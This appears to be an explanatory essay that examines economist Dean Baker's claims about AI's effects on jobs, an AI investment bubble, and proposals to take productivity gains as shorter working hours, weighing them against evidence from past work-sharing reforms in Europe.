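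This may help explain why Fairlie and Wu found so little. They used the household survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 through June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the labor market and unemployment in this group is normally highest. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but that broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. Because the group is so small, the survey could miss a modest effect, though it should have shown a large one.

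Researchers also disagree about the cause of the Stanford gap. Two papers that SIEPR cites found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or control for interest rates and remote work. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of it predates widespread AI use, and that it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive. Like Baker, they see no widespread displacement across the economy, but his sector totals would not reveal the problem they describe.

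The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated how many white-collar jobs employers never created. They extended the 2005–19 trend to the present and found 1.5 million fewer jobs than there would have been if it had continued, as Irwin and Brown reported in November. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings at entry level was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, but the share barely changed across the whole economy.

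A trend line that starts in 2005 is a rough guide to how many jobs there would be without AI. The institute and RAISE US mention higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring as other possible causes of the shortfall. The fall in immigration that Baker emphasizes would also pull employment below an old trend, although it can't easily explain why white-collar jobs shrank while others grew. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the missing jobs would be less than 1 percent of American jobs. That is far from mass unemployment, but it would be a serious loss for people trying to enter those occupations.

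Baker's reasoning implies that job loss from AI should come with fast productivity growth, and productivity is growing fast in one sector. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. Growth in the sector has averaged 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so only about six points are unusual. The sector employs 1.8 percent of workers. If it produces around a twentieth of national output, those six points add roughly 0.3 points to national productivity growth. Some of the six points may come from data centers, which produce a lot with few employees, rather than from people working faster with AI.

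### How much the 2026 data reveal about later years

Amodei's prediction covered five years, and fewer than two have passed. The employment figures mostly reflect what earlier models did in the firms that had adopted them. About 20 percent of firms have adopted AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey, and SIEPR reports that only 5 percent say AI has affected their employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses.

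Meanwhile the technology is improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 23 percent unaided in March and 46 percent in October. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at about three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users.

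OpenAI is an unusually favorable setting, because its staff know the tools and much of their work is already code. Yet even OpenAI said in an earlier post, in September, that bottlenecks would probably keep its overall research progress from rising as fast as such measures. An insurance company has more bottlenecks, including old software, regulators and customers who want to talk to a person. Baker's expectation of gradual change fits this well. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is a good reason not to assume that change over the next three years will be like that of the past three.

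Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did. He thinks AI under senior direction could have done 95 percent of his own work as a junior staffer in the 1990s. The chair's job is safer because it consists largely of meetings, briefings and testimony. This is one economist's judgment about one office, but it fits the age pattern in the payroll data. It also suggests that AI's effect on employment could grow a good deal as more employers reorganize their work, even if AI doesn't improve further.

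The think tank Brookings concludes in a review that present findings are weak signals about the future, partly because earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data. It is equally cautious about pessimistic predictions, and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. In September Baker gave two reasons for his skepticism, one of which was that AI had so far had almost no effect on jobs. This is good evidence that mass unemployment has not begun, but much weaker evidence about 2030, so his case for the longer run has to rest mostly on the forecasts.

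### The AI bubble

Baker also thinks that AI shares and AI investment are in a bubble. In *The Trump Economy*, an October review of economic policy, Baker (2026) wrote that the economy had become "almost completely dependent on the AI bubble". The stock market had risen by more than 80 percent in three years, mainly because of AI companies, adding about $40 trillion to shareholders' wealth. People usually spend close to 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of wealth. At that rate, the rise has increased annual consumption by about $1.2 trillion, or almost 4 percent of GDP.

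Baker argues that AI spending crowds out other investment. Excluding data centers, investment in buildings and other structures has fallen by almost 10 percent since late 2024, and investment in equipment other than information technology has hardly grown. AI may not be the only reason, since in the same post he blames tariffs for raising prices and creating enormous uncertainty.

He still welcomes productivity gains. A technology can raise output even when shares in the companies that sell it fall. Technology shares crashed in 2000, yet productivity growth stayed high until about 2005. AI could likewise make millions of people more productive while competition keeps its price, and its makers' profits, too low to justify today's share prices. Users would then get most of the benefit, and shareholders would lose money.

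The two views are harder to combine if the boom is very large. The case for calling the share prices a bubble rests partly on doubt that AI will produce enough to justify them. If output per hour grew at twice the forecast rate, some of those prices might be reasonable, unless competition or policy kept profits down. If data centers are taking money and workers from factories and housing, the country loses some of what those industries would have produced, and AI's contribution has to exceed that loss for the country to be better off.

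The bubble also complicates Baker's reading of the jobs data. If AI shares are supporting consumer spending worth almost 4 percent of GDP, they are supporting many of the jobs he counts when he finds little sign of displacement. AI could be removing some office jobs while the investment boom creates others, leaving total employment almost unchanged. If share prices collapsed, unemployment could rise quickly because people were spending less, even if AI had replaced hardly anyone. Baker's test would help to distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by weaker spending, since only the former should come with a rapid rise in output per hour.

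## Shorter hours as the way to take the gains: the 2026 proposals and their limits

In three articles between May and October 2026, Baker explained how he would shorten working hours if a large boom did come.

In May, Baker proposed that the overtime premium, the extra hourly pay US law requires for long weeks, start after 34 or 36 hours instead of 40. He would raise it from 50 to 75 percent, as the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing Democrats, had recently suggested. He also wanted the law to guarantee at least two weeks of vacation, paid sick days and family leave. He criticized a new tax break on overtime. In September, he mentioned a standard week of 36 hours, 32 hours "or even less".

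The 40-hour standard comes from the Fair Labor Standards Act, which Congress passed in 1938, not 1937 as Baker says. The standard week was 44 hours at first and has been 40 since October 1940. The act allows longer weeks but makes them more expensive, to encourage employers to hire more people instead.

### What the proposals would do to an employer's costs

Suppose nine people each work 40 hours a week at $30 an hour. If the overtime premium started at 36 hours, each would work four hours of overtime, for a total of 36. At $45 an hour, those hours would cost the firm $1,620 a week. A tenth worker could do them for $1,080, so hiring her would save $540 a week, minus the fixed costs of another employee, such as recruitment, training and insurance. With a 75 percent premium, the saving before those fixed costs would be $810.

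In his 2018 talk, Baker said health insurance and pensions used to make each extra employee so expensive that firms were often better off paying overtime. He thought these costs had become less of an obstacle to hiring, because traditional pensions were disappearing and many employers now contributed less to the insurance of people on short hours. He also expected a higher overtime premium to lead some firms to schedule 35 to 38 hours in a normal week, leaving room to add hours at busy times.

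Employers could get around the new threshold by offering new staff a lower hourly wage. If a firm paid $28.57 an hour instead of $30, a 40-hour week including four hours of overtime would still cost it $1,200. The act also exempts many salaried managers and professionals from overtime pay, including many of the office workers whose jobs AI is most likely to change. A lower threshold would not shorten these exempt employees' week.

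Guaranteed vacation could reach those people too. Two weeks off cuts the year's work by about 4 percent for someone who had no vacation before, and the employer has to cover the time or do without it. Sick days and family leave are harder to schedule, so firms would need some spare staff or temporary help. But better-paid Americans mostly have paid leave already, so a two-week minimum would mainly shorten the work year of people in worse jobs.

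Ending the overtime tax break would probably change hours least. Baker says the break encourages long weeks because workers keep more of their overtime pay. But he points out that employers nearly always decide who works overtime and can usually fire anyone who refuses. The break doesn't make overtime cheaper for employers, so repealing it would matter mainly where firms rely on workers to volunteer for overtime or use it to attract applicants.

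### How long people work elsewhere

Baker said in October that Americans work an average of 1,800 hours a year, compared with 1,690 in Canada, 1,500 in France and 1,330 in Germany. *Why Aren't We Working Less?* (Dermendzhiev, 2026) covers three of these countries and gives almost the same figures for 2023. Baker attributes the shorter work years abroad to shorter weeks and guaranteed leave.

The OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that collects these statistics, warns against comparing levels of hours worked between countries because countries measure hours differently. Baker repeated the warning in a footnote to his 2018 talk. It matters here because Duplaa (2026), in *Temps de travail*, reports that French employees work 121 hours a year less than Germans, while Baker says they work 170 hours more. The likely reason is part-time work, which is common in Germany and lowers the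 average for all workers but not for full-time employees. If so, part of the German figure reflects people in part-time jobs on part-time pay, which makes Germany a less encouraging example than it looks.

Baker considers changes within a country more reliable. In 1970, Americans worked slightly fewer hours than the French and the Dutch, so he doubts that national character explains today's gap. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, made a similar comparison in testimony to a Senate committee, calculating that since 1973 the United States has used less than 8 percent of its productivity gains to shorten hours, while Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands have used 25 to 38 percent (Schor 2025). But even trends can depend on the measure. Dermendzhiev's series shows American hours falling by 7 percent in half a century, while Schor cites one that shows them rising from 1,611 in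 1977 to 1,861 in 2023.

### The October example, corrected

In his October article, Baker imagines that AI raises productivity by a third in ten years. He starts with 150 million workers at 1,800 hours a year each, or 270 billion hours. He says the country could produce the same output in 180 billion hours, which is 1,200 per worker, or 40 weeks of 30 hours.

This is a mistake, because Baker cut hours by a third instead of raising output per hour by a third. If output per hour rises by a third, the same output takes 270 ÷ 1.333 = 202.5 billion hours, or 1,350 per worker. Productivity would have to rise by half to bring the total down to 180 billion. The correction leaves workers with 45 weeks of 30 hours, and seven weeks off instead of twelve. It also makes the plan look less radical, since 1,350 hours is slightly above his figure for Germany and 1,200 is well below it.

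He made a similar slip in May, when he wrote that 20 percent fewer hours would mean 20 percent more jobs, though he called this a crude approximation. The exact figure is 25 percent (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), as he had said in 2018. For 150 million workers, the difference is 7.5 million jobs.

Even the corrected example leaves out the choice between more time off and more income. At 1,350 hours, workers earn the same per year only if their hourly pay rises by a third. They have then taken the whole gain as time off and can't buy more than before. The table shows two alternatives, assuming that hourly pay keeps up with productivity and everyone stays employed.

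| How workers take the gain | Hours per year | Yearly pay | National output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as pay | 1,800 | +33% | +33% |
| Split evenly | about 1,560 | +15% | +15% |
| All as time off | 1,350 | unchanged | unchanged |

Splitting the gains evenly between time off and pay would give people six more 40-hour weeks off each year and a 15 percent raise, which many might prefer to taking all the gains as one or the other. But if hourly pay rose only half as much as productivity, someone working 1,350 hours a year would earn 12.5 percent less than now.

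Taking the gains as shorter hours also weakens Baker's argument about public debt, which relies on a larger GDP. If workers took the whole gain as leisure, GDP would not grow. If they took half of it as leisure, output per worker would rise by about 15 percent over the decade. The Congressional Budget Office's ordinary forecast already implies 16 percent, so the debt would be no easier to carry than the office now expects.

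The example also requires hours to fall very quickly. Dermendzhiev cites research by Boppart and Krusell on 25 rich countries, where hours fell by slightly less than half a percent a year as productivity rose. At that rate, going from 1,800 hours to 1,350 would take about sixty years. Getting there in ten would require hours to fall by 2.8 percent a year.

In *AI, Unemployment and Work* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok makes a similar point to Baker's. He notes that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week would cut total working hours by roughly the same amount. Whether that cut is catastrophic or welcome depends on how the work and the income are distributed. He adds that the American work year has fallen by about 40 percent since 1870, from nearly 3,000 hours, without a rise in unemployment. That is good evidence that an economy can absorb a huge reduction in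 hours, but this one was spread over a century and a half.

### Do shorter hours create jobs?

Economists often object that plans like this commit the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. The amount of work depends on what labor costs and how much people spend. Baker accuses the pessimists of forgetting that hours per worker can change, but total hours can change too. If shorter weeks make each hour of labor more expensive, firms may raise prices, sell less and need fewer hours in total.

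Baker's examples hold output constant because he is answering people who think AI will let far fewer workers produce the same things. If that happened, cutting hours would keep more workers employed. But "shorter work years means more jobs", taken as a general claim, has to be tested against the evidence from actual reforms.

Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, explain why work-sharing can fail. It succeeds in the simplest model, where hourly pay doesn't change and firms can freely exchange hours for workers. But every employee also has fixed costs, which a shorter week spreads over fewer hours. Firms may then prefer paying existing staff overtime to hiring. In practice, monthly pay has almost never fallen with hours, which makes each hour more expensive still. In theory there are exceptions, such as when employers have enough power to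 hold wages down. A shorter week with higher hourly pay can then raise employment, at least for a while.

They then studied five national reforms in Portugal, Italy, France, Belgium and Slovenia between 1995 and 2007, comparing industries where many people worked longer than the new limit with industries where few did. Hours per worker fell by 1.3 percent more in the first group. Employment in that group fell by an estimated 2 percent or more relative to the second. That fall could be due to chance, but the results rule out a rise large enough to replace the lost hours. Because they compared industries within a country, the results would miss any effect that was the same across the whole economy.

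France's move from a 39-hour week to a 35-hour one is the best case for Baker. According to an inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, early forecasts had raised hopes of 700,000 jobs. In *Les effets de la RTT sur l'emploi* (2004), Gubian, Jugnot and colleagues, who had worked on the Labor Ministry's evaluations, put the gain at nearly 350,000 between 1998 and 2002. Actual hours had fallen by less than the forecasts assumed.

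But the French government also cut payroll taxes for firms that shortened hours. Crépon, Leclair and Roux's *RTT, productivité et emploi* (2004) found that firms which switched early with government aid increased employment by 9.9 percent relative to firms that stayed at 39 hours. To get the aid, firms had to promise to expand their staff by at least 6 percent. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the tax cuts and wage restraint had lowered these firms' costs, and that work-sharing was not the main reason they grew. Jugnot reports that the ministry's evaluations found a net effect on employment of 6 to 7 percent in firms with the incentive aid and 3 percent in the others.

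In a simulation that Gubian and colleagues describe, the effect of shorter hours on employment depends heavily on pay and hourly output. Cutting the week by one hour for 13.5 million private-sector workers creates 308,000 jobs after five years, if nothing else changes. Keeping monthly pay the same removes 145,000 of those jobs. If workers also produce enough extra per hour to make up for the lost time, another 223,000 jobs disappear, leaving employment lower than before.

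The earlier reforms had worse results. France cut the week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, shortly after raising the minimum wage by 5 percent. *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (Crépon and Kramarz, 2002) compared people who had worked at least 40 hours with people already on 36 to 39, and estimated job losses of 2 to 4 percent, with minimum-wage workers affected most. German unions negotiated shorter weeks industry by industry from 1985. *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (Hunt, 1999) used the differences between industries and found that hourly wages rose enough to make up for the lost hours, but that employment may have fallen.

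A 1996 law cut Portugal's standard week from 44 hours to 40 without compensating employers. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024) compared firms that had workers above the new limit with firms that had none. In the affected firms, hours per worker fell by about 6 percent and hourly pay rose by about 6 percent. Employment fell by roughly 2 percent, mainly because the firms hired fewer people, and sales fell by 4 percent. Sales per hour rose by 4.4 percent, which covered much but not all of the extra cost. Raposo and van Ours, whom Asai and colleagues cite, had instead found that employment grew faster in the local labor markets that the law affected most.

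Portugal's overtime premium was 50 percent for the first hour and 75 percent after that, and firms did not use overtime to replace the lost time. This supports Baker's view that an expensive premium can actually shorten the week. Asai and colleagues also looked at firms that had shortened hours earlier, through agreements with unions. Their productivity rose by as much as their hourly pay, sales did not fall, and employment neither fell nor rose. These firms probably moved first because shorter hours suited them, but they resemble the situation Baker has in mind, where higher productivity covers the cost of the shorter week.

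These reforms are evidence against cutting hours now to create jobs, and Baker himself urged caution in 2011 about doing so at full employment. They are weaker evidence against shortening hours gradually as AI raises output per hour, because none of them came during a productivity boom like the one in his example.

Schor has studied companies that gave their staff a four-day, 32-hour week without cutting pay. All 20 measures of well-being she tracks improved significantly. Nearly all the companies kept the schedule, and many reported higher productivity. Because the companies adopted it voluntarily, they may be unusually well suited to it. A company that gets five days' output from four has raised output per hour by 25 percent, so it doesn't need to hire anyone to make up for the shorter hours.

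### When the hours are hard to share

Baker treats all hours of work as interchangeable in his arithmetic. Suppose a town has 300 nurses and 300 programmers, all working 1,800 hours a year. AI doubles programmers' hourly output but leaves nurses' unchanged. If the town wants the same amount of nursing and programming as before, it needs 25 percent fewer hours in total, so productivity has risen by a third. But if everyone moves to 1,350 hours a year, the town needs 400 nurses and only 200 programmers.

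The total is still 600 jobs, but 100 programmers are out of work unless they can become nurses. Some could retrain over ten years, and students could choose different careers. In the meantime, the hospital would be short of staff and would have to raise hourly pay by a third without any productivity gain to cover it. More vacation for everyone would not solve this. Shortening hours further for programmers alone would save more of their jobs, but at some point they would object to the loss of income.

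Pay might also fall with hours. A reader of Baker's October article asked whether employers would lower salaries if people worked 30 hours instead of 40. US overtime law does not protect weekly pay, so a worker on $30 an hour whose employer cut her week from 40 hours to 36 would earn $1,080 instead of $1,200. Baker proposes no rule against this in his three articles. He relies on workers' bargaining power, which he would strengthen through unions and a higher minimum wage. Batut and colleagues mention Canada as the exception, where pay did fall with hours. They cite research that found no employment gain in the regions the reform affected most, even though employers did not face the higher hourly cost.

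Employers may also prefer more output to shorter weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, quotes the chief technology officer of Dun & Bradstreet, a business data company, on a job that AI had reduced from eight hours to two. The executive concluded that he could now get 20 hours of work. If customers buy the extra output, employers don't have to cut jobs, but their staff still work five days a week. Schor therefore thinks the country won't reach a 32-hour week without government help.

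The limits are much tighter if AI can do almost everything. If output per hour were ten times today's level, each worker could produce her share of what the country makes now in 180 hours a year, or four and a half 40-hour weeks. She would need ten times her current hourly pay to keep the same yearly income, and her employer would pay that only if AI couldn't do her work for less. A 75 percent overtime premium, like a $28 minimum wage, might then only lead employers to replace workers sooner.

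### Guaranteed income and the checks

A guaranteed income is a regular government payment that would reach people even if no one wanted to employ them. In an undated post, Baker calls it a good idea in the abstract but would not make it a top priority while millions of Americans can't afford child care or have inadequate housing and health care. He notes that $1,000 a month would not cover these things. He would first make sure everyone had access to them, and he thinks a guaranteed income makes more sense in countries where everyone already does. He says this ranking assumes AI will not take all the jobs.

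In May he added a political objection. When Democrats last controlled the White House and Congress, they could not get a modest increase in the child tax credit through the Senate. He thinks variations on century-old laws have a better chance than something that seems completely new. He may be right, but Congress has not shortened the standard week since 1940, and Baker blames powerful business interests for blocking further cuts. He pointed out in 2018 that states could act first, because federal law sets only a minimum and they can require a higher overtime premium or a shorter standard week.

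Baker's fallback, having the government send out checks, works well for a temporary shortfall in spending, because the checks can stop once firms are hiring again. If AI left little paid work to share, the checks would have to continue indefinitely as a guaranteed income. Baker would then need the policy he considers hardest to get through Congress.
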